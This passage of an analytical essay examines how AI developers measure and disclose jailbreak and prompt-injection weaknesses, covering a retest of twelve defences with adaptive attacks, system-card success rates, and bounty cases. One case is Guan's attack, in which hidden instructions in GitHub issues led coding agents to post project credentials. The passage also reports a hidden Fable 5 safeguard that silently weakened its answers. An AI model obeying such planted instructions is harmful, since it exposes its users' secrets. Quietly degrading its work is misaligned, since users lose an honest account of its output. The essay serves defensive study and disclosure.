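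By saying that the filters fall short for *stronger* models, Amodei also implied that they are adequate for the models Anthropic already sells. As in Williamson's case, the admission does not support the more favorable claim beside it, and readers should judge Anthropic's statements about how well its released models resist jailbreaks by the evidence for them.

### What the share price says about the cost

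Anthropic had been a listed company for only eleven days when the essay appeared. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company's shares rose by $14.57 that day, or 15.9%, to close at $106.45. In Telang and Wattal's study, by contrast, software vendors' shares fell by an average of 0.63% when somebody announced a flaw in their products.

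The rise in Anthropic's shares that day is weak evidence that the admission did the company no harm, or even helped it, because investors had several things to react to. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. Anthropic had not confirmed them and some experts were sceptical, but a trader who believed them had a reason to buy that was unrelated to filters. The shares were up about 7% when the market opened, so more than half the day's gain came later. Telang and Wattal's figure is also an average over many announcements, whereas this is a single day's trading in a newly listed company.

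The pause could still explain some of the rise. Investors may have taken it to mean that Anthropic's next models were so capable that the company was afraid to release them, which would appeal to shareholders. They may also have thought that a careful developer was less likely to cause a disaster or provoke a harsh law. Anthropic also had critics to answer. Nolan reports that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared earlier in November that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and that more than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading.

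The pause may still have cost the company money. A share price reflects everything investors expect from a company, so it can rise on a day when the company gives up revenue. Amodei argued that even six weeks was a substantial delay, because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He was talking about training, and he had an interest in making the sacrifice sound large, but postponing the release of a finished model also gives competitors time to win customers.

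The rise matters more for how readers should interpret the next pause. If other developers conclude from Anthropic's example that investors reward a pause, more of them will cite safety as the reason for delays they had already planned. A pause would then be weaker evidence that a developer's filters are inadequate, just as an admission is weaker evidence once firms learn that candour attracts customers.

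## Twelve published AI defences tested again, 2025

When Amodei wrote that Anthropic's classifiers were not yet good enough for stronger models, he gave no test results. An attack success rate would have told readers more, but a low rate can mean that the test was easy. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) put twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection through harder tests. Most of the defences' designers had reported attack success rates near zero, but in the new tests the rates were above 90% for most of the twelve.

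### How the retest worked

The fourteen authors came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, two universities and several smaller organisations. Nasr and colleagues later presented the study at USENIX Security 2026, an academic conference. They chose the twelve defences to cover a wide range of techniques, so the sample is not random. Some defences add instructions, for example by repeating the user's request to keep the model on task. Others train the model further on examples of attacks, or screen what it reads with a separate filter. Two rely on a check that the attacker supposedly does not know about.

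The researchers tested each defence using its designers' evaluation procedure and sometimes added another benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). They tested eight of the twelve on AgentDojo, a simulated office in which an AI agent handles messages, files and travel bookings while an attacker plants text in what the agent reads.

The main change was that Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks instead of a fixed list written earlier. An automated attacker tried something, saw how the defended system responded and revised its next attempt. The attacker used on AgentDojo could query the system up to 800 times in each scenario. They also held a contest with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants, and they checked by hand that successful attacks had not merely exploited a weakness in the scoring.

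| Type of defence | Defences | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added instructions | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | 28% and 21% for the first two | 99%, 95% and 98% |
| Further training | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 2% for MetaSecAlign | 100%, 100% and 96% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | 15%, 26%, 0% and 28% | 90%, 94%, 71% and 90% |
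| Hidden check | Data Sentinel, MELON | Near zero and 0% | Every case and 89% |

Where the researchers tested a defence with several models, the table gives the results with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fixed-attack figures for MetaSecAlign and Data Sentinel come from their designers. Several of the other fixed-attack figures are well above zero because a defence's score depends heavily on the model it is used with. Spotlighting let through 28% of the fixed attacks with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but 1% with MetaSecAlign.

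Some of the authors reported bad results for defences they had ties to. Google makes Model Armor, and Sander Schulhoff, one of the lead authors, had published a guide to Prompt Sandwiching. Schulhoff also belonged to HackAPrompt, which runs contests in attacking AI systems and benefits if developers think such contests are necessary. But anyone can repeat most of the tests, because the defences' designers had published their methods. In an earlier study, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues used other attacks and similarly bypassed all eight defences they tried, with success rates consistently over 50%.

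### Why a fixed test flatters a defence

The designers may have reported their results accurately. A defence can block nearly every attack in a fixed test because its designers built it with those attacks, or similar ones, in mind. Nasr and colleagues point out that the public collections of attacks are small, so a defence can learn to block those attacks without getting much better at blocking others.

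Suppose there are 1,000 possible attacks, of which 50 are in a public collection. A defence blocks all 50, and 90% of the rest. In a test that uses only the public collection, the attack success rate is 0%. But an attacker who tries ten of the other attacks at random has about a 65% chance that at least one works (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and one who learns from each failure will probably do better.

Old attacks can also stop working for reasons unrelated to the defence. On AgentDojo, the fixed attack never succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, even with no added defence. Anyone who used that attack to test a new defence on the model would have measured a success rate of 0%, whether or not the defence did anything. Adaptive attacks succeeded in 75% of scenarios against the undefended model, and in 47% to 81% when the researchers added one of the defences.

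A near-zero result on a fixed test is weak evidence that a defence is strong. Suppose every strong defence gets such a result. A majority of these twelve defences, so at least seven, also got one, although adaptive attacks later broke them. The likelihood ratio is then at most 12/7, or about 1.7, so by Bayes' rule the result would raise a reader's confidence that a defence is strong from 50% to at most about 63%. Twelve deliberately chosen defences cannot give a precise ratio, but they show that such results are common among weak defences.

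Researchers had already regularly broken published defences for image-recognition systems with variants of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues argue that testing of language models is now worse than testing of image systems was a decade earlier. They want designers to try as hard as they can to break their own defences before publishing. Few designers do this, and one reason may be that they risk having nothing to publish.

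### Research defences and finished products

Most of the twelve defences were published research methods, and none was a complete AI product. Even Model Armor, a commercial filter, is only one part of a larger system. A developer can combine several defences, watch for suspicious activity and ban accounts. Nasr and colleagues found that combining filters did not stop their attacks, but they did not test a developer's whole set of protections. Their study therefore does not show that any developer's figure for its own product is false.

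The researchers also gave their automated attackers some help. When attacking a filter, for example, the attacker received the filter's confidence score for whether an input was malicious, which a criminal might not have. Such help raised success rates, but attacks often worked without it. With Llama 3.3 as the underlying model, attacks on MELON succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker had no information about the defence and 95% when it had the details. The contest participants did not know which defences they faced, but together they still beat every challenge.

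The study did not measure the resources an attack requires. The researchers assumed a well-equipped attacker because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all. They acknowledge that a filter that stops unskilled attackers may still be worth having. A filter may also make the product worse. PIGuard resisted attacks better than the other filters, but it reduced the share of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%. A low attack success rate is therefore hard to judge unless the developer also reports how well the system does its normal work.

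Nasr and colleagues left out one promising group of defences, which make the agent plan its actions before it reads any untrusted text. In most of the paper's scenarios, the attacks would be bound to fail against these defences, because text that the agent reads later cannot change the plan. This approach resembles David C's advice to limit what a system can do while it handles a stranger's text. It does not suit many useful tasks, such as following instructions in a colleague's email, because the agent must act on what it reads.

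### Repeated attempts

The contest shows why it matters whether a percentage counts attempts or targets. In the challenge that used MELON, at most 2.4% of participants' submissions succeeded, whichever model was used. MELON looks strong by that measure, but it failed on every target because somebody eventually got through.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

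1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the probability that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. After 300 attempts, the chance is about 95%. The same arithmetic applies to an attacker who sends one malicious email to each of 300 people and needs only one victim.

Real attempts are rarely independent, and assuming they are can overstate or understate an attacker's chance of success. Suppose 1% of agents obey a particular malicious email every time and the other 99% never do. The average success rate is 1%, but an attacker who sends that email to one agent 100 times also has only a 1% chance of succeeding. Now suppose the attacker learns from each failure, so that the chance of success rises by one percentage point per attempt, from 1% on the first to 10% on the tenth. The chance of at least one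 success in ten attempts is then about 43%, whereas ten independent attempts at 1% would give less than 10%.

Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, measured the effect of repetition in a benchmark presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference. They used three models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, as both attackers and defenders in 21 scenarios. Each of the 945 contests lasted up to 15 rounds. The attacker could see all the earlier replies, while the defender started each round with no memory of the last. The researchers then worked out what the success rate would have been if they had stopped counting earlier:

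| Rounds counted | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% | 9.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% | 11.4% |

These percentages are shares of contests in which the attacker had succeeded at least once. In the conference abstract, Jain and colleagues give a slightly higher range after 15 rounds, 8.3% to 19.0%. The overall rate was still rising when the contests ended, so the 15-round figures are not an upper limit on what a patient attacker could achieve.

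Attackers would have won only about 5% of contests if each of their 15 attempts had independently succeeded at the first-round rate. They seem to have learned from one attempt to the next, although three first-round successes are too few to prove it. A separate experiment on three scenarios gives better evidence. With the same limit of 15 attempts, attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the defender's replies won 13 of 36 contests, while attackers who could not see them won none of 36.

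Part of the rise comes from how Jain and colleagues built the benchmark. They revised its scenarios so that successful attacks could emerge over several rounds, and a scenario that every attacker beat immediately would have been less useful to them. The defender's lack of memory also contributes. In another experiment, letting the defender remember earlier rounds cut the attacker's success rate from 57% to 31%. An attacker who can start a new session for each attempt avoids that disadvantage.

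The averages also hide large differences between tasks. In a scenario where a coding assistant had to protect a previous user's password, Opus 4.6 failed in 9 of 15 contests and the other two models failed in one each. In a scenario about reviewing conference papers, Gemini failed in 8 of 15 and the others failed in none. Larger follow-up tests confirmed both patterns. A company choosing a coding assistant would therefore learn little from the overall ranking, in which Opus did best.

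### What the percentages in system cards count

A system card is a report that a developer publishes about a model, describing how it tested the model and what it found. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company called its safeguards "our most robust yet", which commits it only to a comparison with its own earlier work. It later added numbers, which are in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Coverage by VentureBeat and Digital Applied (2026) gives figures from two of Anthropic's cards, and SecurityWeek reported a result from Google DeepMind's research. The percentages do not all measure the same thing:

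| Model and setting | Attack success rate | What it counts | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, user attacks the model directly | 0.05% | Attempts | Written by OpenAI's automated attacker |
| Three GPT-5.6 models, instructions hidden in outside material | 2.94% to 3.77% | Attempts | OpenAI's in-house tests |
| Claude Opus 4.6, without safeguards | 17.8% at one attempt, 78.6% by the 200th | Targets broken so far | Up to 200 attempts |
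| Claude Fable 5, coding | 0.41% | Attempts or scenarios | Adaptive, 200 attempts per scenario |
| Gemini 2.5, email | 53.6% | Success of an attack refined by trial and error | Adaptive, in-house |

OpenAI's 0.05% figure covers users who attack the model themselves, so it is the least relevant to someone worried about malicious emails. The figures for hidden instructions are about 60 to 75 times higher. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 1,400 attempts for an even chance of success at 0.05%, but only about 18 at 3.77%. TechRepublic notes that the percentages describe attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a break-in at a customer's company.

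Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.6 are more useful because they cover repeated attempts by an attacker. The attempts were not independent. At 17.8% per attempt, independent attacks would have broken 79% of targets after eight attempts, but it took 200 to reach that level. Some targets were evidently broken easily, while others withstood almost every attempt. With Anthropic's safeguards on, the rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%. A buyer who saw only the single-attempt figure would have greatly underestimated the risk from a determined attacker.

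The 0.41% figure for Fable 5 is harder to interpret. Digital Applied's headline describes it as "adaptive-attack success", with 200 attempts per scenario. If that means the attacker broke 0.41% of *scenarios* within 200 attempts, the model resisted very well. If it means that 0.41% of *attempts* succeeded, the attacker would have broken about 56% of the scenarios, assuming the attempts were independent. Either way, Fable 5 did better than Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 2.09%, provided that Anthropic tested both in the same way.

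Google's 53.6% and OpenAI's 3.77% cannot be used to rank the companies, because they were measured differently. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* explains that the company first refines an attack until it is as strong as possible, then measures how often it extracts private information from many different conversations. OpenAI averaged over its attacker's attempts, including the poor ones. A developer that tests its model harder will publish a worse number. Google's figure is most informative when compared with its own earlier result of 99.8% for the same kind of attack against Gemini 2.0.

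An outside test makes it easier to compare developers. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5, a close relative of Fable 5, had the best result yet on a prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan, an AI security company. A developer cannot make an outsider's benchmark easier for its own model, though it can choose which benchmarks to mention. But coming first shows only that the other models did worse, and buyers would still need to know how many attempts the attackers had and how many targets they broke.

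## Bug bounties paid without public notice, 2025 and 2026

When an outsider finds a working attack on a product already in use, its developer has to decide whether to tell users. In October 2025, security researcher Aonan Guan reported such an attack to Anthropic. He and several colleagues then found that similar attacks worked on AI agents from Google and from GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary that hosts software projects. All three companies confirmed the findings and paid bounties, but according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*, none of them issued an advisory or a CVE number. Guan described all three attacks on his website on 15 April 2026.

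### How the companies answered Guan

People who work on a GitHub project propose changes to it in "pull requests" and report problems in "issues". Strangers can write either on many public projects. GitHub can also start automatic jobs when somebody posts one, and the three agents run as such jobs. Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review checks proposed changes for security flaws, Google's Gemini CLI Action does routine chores, and GitHub's Copilot Agent tries to solve any issue that a programmer assigns to it. The agents run in the same environment as the project's credentials, such as the key through which the project pays for the AI model and a token that allows changes to the project.

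Guan (2026), in *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft*, showed that a project's AI agent would follow instructions a stranger had written in a pull request or issue, and post the project's credentials where the stranger could read them. With Anthropic's and Google's agents, posting the text could be enough to trigger the attack. With Copilot, a programmer first had to assign the issue to it, but the attacker could hide the instructions in a part of the text that GitHub does not display. Guan also got past all three further protections that GitHub had added against credential theft.

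| Company | Bounty | The company's view of the flaw | What it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $100 | Critical, 9.4 out of 10 | Blocked one command and added a warning to the documentation |
| Google | $1,337 | Accepted the report | Added cautions to the agent's standing instructions |
| GitHub | $500 | A known "architectural limitation" | Said it was exploring further restrictions |

The Next Web described the amount of Google's payment as undisclosed, but Guan and SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* give the figure.

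Anthropic first scored the flaw at 9.3. It asked whether the attack could also steal GitHub tokens, and in November, after learning that it could, Anthropic raised the score to 9.4 and paid Guan. Most of the software industry uses this scale, on which flaws scoring 9.0 or higher count as critical. The score reflects how easy and how damaging an attack would be on an affected system, not how many systems are affected. It is still good evidence that Anthropic took the flaw seriously, because the company had no reason to exaggerate a weakness in its own product and gave the score privately to someone who already knew the facts.

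Anthropic also told Guan that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". That is hard to reconcile with the flaw's critical score, because a successful attack is hardly a critical flaw if nobody should expect the tool to resist it. If the flaw was critical, the people running the tool had reason to want to know about it.

GitHub first closed Guan's report, saying that the issue was known and posed no significant risk, and that its staff could not reproduce it. Guan then reverse-engineered Copilot's program and found a filter that GitHub had written to keep credentials away from the commands the agent runs. The filter covered one part of the program but left the same credentials readable in another. GitHub reopened the report and paid him, though it still described the exposure as a known consequence of its design. Guan had the stronger argument, since a company has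 little reason to build a filter against something it considers harmless.

Neither Anthropic's fix nor Google's removed the cause. Guan told SecurityWeek that the attack on Anthropic's tool should still work in principle with different wording, though he had not tried a full bypass. He said another common command reveals the same information as the one Anthropic blocked. Google left all its agent's abilities in place and only added further instructions to be careful. Nasr and colleagues had easily beaten this kind of defence on other systems.

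The danger to actual projects is harder to judge. Guan did not report that anyone had used the technique to steal real credentials. He noted that GitHub by default withholds a project's credentials from jobs that run on a stranger's copy of the code. So an outsider could attack Anthropic's reviewer only on projects that had relaxed this rule, and nobody has published a count of those.

### Whom a quiet fix leaves exposed

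In the documentation for Claude Code Security Review, Anthropic now warns that the tool is "not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and that people should use it only on pull requests they trust. It recommends that maintainers approve every outside contributor's work before the tool runs. This is much more useful than calling prompt injection an unsolved problem, because it names the product and tells readers what to do. People installing the tool today will probably see the warning, but those who installed it before Guan's report had no particular reason to read the page again.

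The sample settings in the same documentation fetch the newest version of the tool each time it runs, so users who copied them received Anthropic's fix automatically. But many programmers "pin" the tools they depend on, which means telling GitHub to keep using one specific version. Pinning protects them if an attacker takes over a tool and releases a malicious update, but it also kept them on the vulnerable version after Anthropic's fix. Because the vulnerability had no CVE number, their security scanners could not warn them.

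Updating would not have been enough, because a project key copied in October would have kept working until the owner replaced it. The owner could have searched the logs of past jobs, where Guan showed that stolen credentials might appear, but would have needed to know to look. Guan eventually told owners in a post, about five months after Anthropic had paid him. Under Google Project Zero's policy, the details of a flaw reported in October and patched on time would have come out by the end of February.

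Users also cannot take much reassurance from the lack of a notice. Suppose that makers publish a notice for 20% of the serious prompt injection flaws they fix, and that a project's owner thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain tool had such a flaw last year. The chance of seeing no notice is then 80% if the tool had a flaw and 100% if it didn't, so the lack of a notice lowers the owner's estimate only to about 44%. If makers always published, it would lower the estimate to zero.

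### Anthropic's notices for other flaws

Anthropic could get CVE numbers when it wanted them. On 6 February 2026 the software company GitLab listed two flaws in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in its public database of advisories. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25723* (2026) describes a way for the agent to write files where it should not. It says that users with automatic updates already have the fix and advises everyone else to update. Users of pinned versions of the security reviewer needed the same advice. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026) describes a flaw in the agent's sandbox, a set of restrictions that confines a program to part of a computer. Malicious code inside the sandbox could plant settings that took effect outside it the next time Claude Code started.

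Anthropic was less open about two flaws in the part of the sandbox that limits which websites Claude Code can reach. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* reports that the first flaw caused a setting meant to block all outgoing traffic to allow all of it. Anthropic fixed this flaw on 26 November 2025. The flaw got a CVE number, but for a software library inside Claude Code that few users knew by name. Guan complained that a team relying on the setting "had no way to know the sandbox was effectively off" and received no notice afterwards.

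The second flaw let a program reach a forbidden site by disguising its address as a permitted one. It existed from the sandbox's release on 20 October 2025 until the end of March 2026. Anthropic gave it no CVE number and did not mention it in the release notes. When Guan complained, the company replied that its staff had found the flaw first. Anthropic had put the corrected code in a public repository on 27 March and in Claude Code on 31 March, before Guan's report arrived on 3 April.

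Those dates are good evidence of who found the flaw, and outsiders can check the public code, but they do not explain why users were not told. Microsoft had also left flaws found by its own staff out of its bulletins, which made users of the faulty software no safer. Anyone could study Anthropic's fix in the public code four days before users received it, yet users who read only the release notes could not learn that there had been a flaw.

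Companies are more willing to publicise one another's flaws than their own. Microsoft's threat intelligence team published its finding that another Anthropic tool, the Claude Code GitHub Action, could expose a project's secrets while reading untrusted text. When Guan found the same kind of weakness in Copilot, GitHub, which Microsoft owns, issued no advisory.

### Flaws in hosted services

When a company fixes a flaw on its own servers, customers have nothing to install, so the strongest reason to publish an advisory no longer applies. Microsoft still published one for EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in its office software. Researchers at Aim Security had found that an attacker could email hidden instructions to a Copilot user. When the user later asked Copilot about something else, it might read the email as background and send private data to the attacker, without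 the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed its servers and gave the flaw a number, CVE-2025-32711, in June 2025. It said the flaw had affected no customers, but only Microsoft could check this.

Microsoft had promised in 2024 to assign CVE numbers to critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers did not have to act. This was a considerable change, because the company had once left numbers off flaws that customers did have to patch. The wider practice was still unsettled. For a 2025 conference, the CVE Board, which oversees the catalogue, proposed a panel on cloud vulnerabilities and what it called "no-action CVEs".

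Customers can use such a notice even when they have nothing to install. A company that let Copilot read its legal files can ask Microsoft what the assistant did with them before the fix, or decide to give it fewer files in future. Without the notice, the company would have had no reason to ask.

Past users of a hosted service may depend entirely on the provider to learn whether they were attacked. ShadowLeak, a flaw that the security company Radware found in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, is an example. An attacker could hide instructions in an email, and when Deep Research went through the user's inbox, it would send personal information to the attacker. The data left from OpenAI's servers instead of the user's computer, so a company watching its own network would have seen nothing unusual. Only OpenAI had records that could show whether this had happened to a particular customer.

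OpenAI told Radware in September 2025 that it had fixed the ShadowLeak flaw. Radware soon found a variant that got around the fix, and OpenAI had to make a second one in December. The first fix had stopped the agent from composing web addresses that carried stolen data, but in the variant the attacker supplied a set of finished addresses for the agent to choose from. OpenAI may well have believed in September that the first fix was sufficient. But for about three months, a customer who had heard that ShadowLeak was fixed would have been wrong to think the danger had passed. Radware knew what to retest because it had found the original flaw, and other researchers could try only because Radware had published its work.

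### What AI companies ask researchers to report

Guan could at least send his findings to companies that wanted them. Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined how 264 companies with substantial AI products receive reports of flaws. They took the companies from the product lists of Gartner, a market research firm, and read every disclosure policy they could find. Their main percentages have very different bases:

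| Finding | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No public way to report a flaw | 96 of 264 companies | 36% |
| Policy mentions AI flaws or risks | 48 of 264 companies | 18% |
| Prompt injection accepted | 10 of 14 mentions in policies | 71% |
| Jailbreaks accepted | 3 of 11 mentions in policies | 27% |

The 71% does not describe the industry, because it covers only the 14 policies that took a position on prompt injection. If one more of them had rejected such reports instead of accepting them, the figure would have been seven percentage points lower. Of all 264 companies, about 4% explicitly invited reports of prompt injection and about 1% invited reports of jailbreaks. Most of the others had no policy or had one that did not mention the subject. A company with no stated position might still accept a report of a prompt injection that steals data, if it accepts any report of stolen data.

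For the 36% figure, Piao and colleagues counted a company as having a channel even if it offered only an email address, as 21 did. About a quarter of the 96 companies without a channel published other information about their security. Companies that develop AI models did better than the rest. Only 8% of them had no channel, and 48% mentioned AI flaws.

Companies gave several reasons for excluding some AI flaws from their bug bounties. Eight wanted evidence of real harm, seven said they expected the behaviour from a model, and five said the results could not be reproduced reliably. Two, including OpenAI, said that some problems cannot be patched. Google said that a jailbreak affects only "a user's own session". This distinguishes jailbreaks from prompt injections, but it is a poor reason to ignore a jailbreak that helps a user harm somebody else.

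A company can welcome reports of AI flaws without telling its customers what researchers find. Piao and colleagues put nine companies, including Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, in their most welcoming group. These companies tell researchers which AI flaws they want to hear about, and several have separate channels for reporting them. The study measured how companies receive reports, but not how many reports led to a public notice. Customers would need that figure to interpret a company's silence.

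### Whether prompt injections deserve CVE numbers

Anthropic, Google and GitHub arguably had nothing to announce. A CVE record normally lists which versions of a product have a flaw and which do not. But prompt injection affects every version of every agent, so a researcher who gets one to obey a malicious email has only demonstrated a known limit again. In August 2025 the researcher Johann Rehberger published a long series of such demonstrations against different products. Willison observed in *The Summer of Johann* that every one of them began by showing a model untrusted text. If each successful wording received a CVE number, security teams would get a stream of alerts with the same advice and would probably stop reading them.

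Guan accepts part of this. He wrote that the injection in his attacks "is not a bug", because an agent has to read pull requests and issues to do its job. Publishing an advisory that a flaw is "fixed in the latest version" could even do harm if the maker has only blocked one wording. Google's added cautions might have led to such an advisory.

The argument works well when users couldn't act on a notice about the attack. If a web page makes a chatbot give a silly answer, and the chatbot has no tools and no access to private data, a CVE number would help nobody. The same goes for a newly worded attack on Anthropic's security reviewer, now that Anthropic tells users not to run the reviewer on work they don't trust.

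It does not cover the flaws Guan reported, because the companies could have changed much besides the model. Anthropic had let a code-review agent run almost any command in a place where it could read the project's credentials. Guan recommended giving such an agent only the tools it needs. GitHub's filter had a hole, and the CVE Program's rules allow a number for a specific flaw of that kind. In both products, a programmer could identify the faulty code, and fixing it would make the product safer even if the model remained just as easy to deceive.

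The CVE Program has been moving towards a similar distinction. According to the security company Zafran's *No CVE, No Problem*, AI and vulnerability specialists formed a working group in August 2024 to advise on which AI flaws should get CVE numbers. The group drafted a guide that covers prompt injection, and CVE Board minutes record its view that most problems arise in applications that use AI models rather than in the models themselves.

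GitLab has shown that a notice about prompt injection can be ordinary. A CVE record reproduced by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, describes a flaw that let an attacker use prompt injection to read a private issue in GitLab's software. It lists three ranges of affected versions, so an administrator can tell whether to update. This is useful to readers without any claim that GitLab has solved prompt injection.

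A notice is also useful whenever somebody may already have stolen a password or key, because the owner has to replace it whether the thief used a buffer overflow or a sentence in an issue. This is the best reason to think Anthropic should have published an advisory in November 2025. The company had concluded that attackers could take credentials, and only their owners could replace them.

By the summer of 2026, the companies treated at least some of these flaws more like ordinary vulnerabilities. *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) describes research that the security company Novee presented in August. Novee had attacked the companies' agents through issues in their own GitHub projects, using the default settings. Anthropic released several patches and eventually assigned the number CVE-2026-54316. Google scored its flaw at 10.0, the maximum,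 and changed which material its agent trusts when it runs unattended, even though this would break some users' existing setups. OpenAI separated the stages of its own automated work and documented that one of the files its agent reads could contain an attacker's instructions.

*Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026) reports that on 28 July 2026 the CVE Program authorised Anthropic to issue CVE numbers for flaws in its own software and services. This makes it easier for Anthropic to publish a notice, but it also lets Anthropic decide first whether a flaw in its products deserves a number. A researcher who disagrees is in a stronger position once the flaw is public, so the rules give her some reason to publish, as Guan did in April.

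## The dispute over the Claude Fable 5 jailbreak, 2026

Anthropic, Google and GitHub paid a few small bounties for Guan's reports and quietly made some repairs. In June 2026, a report about another Anthropic product, Claude Fable 5, led to its withdrawal from the market for almost three weeks. Researchers at Amazon had got the model, the most capable Anthropic had released to the public, to do security work that its safeguards should have blocked. Anthropic called the finding minor, but the US government treated it as a national security matter. Hardly anyone else had read the report.

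### What Anthropic claimed at launch

Anthropic released one model in two versions on 9 June. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted organisations that defend important software, through Project Glasswing. Claude Fable 5, which has extra safety classifiers, went to everyone else. When a classifier flags a request about hacking, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. The classifiers matter because the underlying model is very good at attacking software. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Mythos 5 wrote a full working exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) in 88.4% of trials on part of the Firefox browser, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8.

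Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), called the safeguards "robust enough for a general release". It cited as evidence a bug bounty that had produced no universal jailbreaks "in over 1,000 hours of testing". It also acknowledged that probably nobody could prevent such jailbreaks completely, and that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first test.

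The general concession did Anthropic little harm, for the same reasons that OpenAI's admission about prompt injection had done OpenAI little harm. The sentence about UK AISI was more valuable, because it concerned Anthropic's own new product and outsiders could not have known about the test. The system card goes further and prints the findings in UK AISI's own words. Within a few hours, UK AISI's testers had a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days they had extended it to longer tasks, where it "sometimes enabled multiple steps of malicious agentic tool-calls", though they could not reliably complete a long task. UK AISI added that these results were interim and did not measure how Fable 5 compares with other models.

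None of this contradicts the claim about universal jailbreaks, because Anthropic defined the term strictly. A footnote to the announcement defines a universal jailbreak as one that lets a user work with the model as if it had no safeguards. A reader who saw only the headline claim would not have guessed that experts got past the safeguards on the first day of trying.

Anthropic also reported that an unnamed outside partner had found Fable 5's safeguards the most robust of any model it tested. Fable 5 complied with none of the partner's harmful single requests, even when the partner added any of 30 public jailbreak techniques. This was a fixed test, and in Nasr and colleagues' study, such tests had made the defences look stronger than they were. UK AISI's testers, who could adapt their attacks, did get Fable 5 to answer such requests.

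### The safeguard that users could not see

The first controversy concerned a safeguard against requests to help develop frontier language models, which Anthropic described in the system card but left out of the announcement. In the announcement, Anthropic promised to discuss each of Fable 5's new safeguards "in turn", and described classifiers for three subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers). It said that users would always be told when one of these classifiers sent their request to Opus 4.8.

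That safeguard was the one hidden from users. On 10 June, Fortune (2026) quoted the original system card's description of it as "not visible to the user". Fable 5 still answered such requests, but Anthropic used "interventions to limit Claude's effectiveness". Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

An article in Fortune (2026) said the next day that Fable 5 would silently pass these requests to a less capable model, which seems to mix up the original safeguard with its replacement. At first, Fable 5 gave deliberately weaker answers without telling users. Anthropic's change log for the system card records on 11 June that the safeguard had been changed to fall back to an Opus model. The company's developer account, quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, said that flagged requests would "visibly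 fall back to Opus 4.8" from that week. Anthropic had told users about the cybersecurity classifiers from the start.

Anthropic apologised for "the wrong tradeoff". It explained that users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it needs time to make one robust, but it could release a hidden one quickly and aim it more narrowly. That is a believable engineering reason for hiding the safeguard from the people it was meant to stop, but it does not explain why Anthropic disclosed the safeguard only in a document of more than 300 pages rather than in the announcement that most customers would read.

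### What 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak supports

Suppose people who attack Fable 5 discover universal jailbreaks at random, at an average rate of r per 1,000 hours. The probability of finding none in 1,000 hours is then:

e⁻ʳ

If the true rate is about 3 finds per 1,000 hours, a 1,000-hour bounty has a 5% chance of finding nothing. Finding nothing is therefore good evidence against a rate above 3, which is the usual 95% upper limit, but poor evidence against lower rates. At a true rate of 0.7, the bounty would find nothing about half the time.

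The difference matters after release, when many more people attack the model. Ten thousand hours of similar effort would produce 30 universal jailbreaks on average at the upper limit of 3 per 1,000 hours, and seven at a rate of 0.7. The true rate could also be zero, and the bounty results alone are not enough to determine which is right. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to the model, and 5,000 of them spending two hours each would supply the 10,000 hours. If one person found a universal jailbreak and published it, everyone else could use it.

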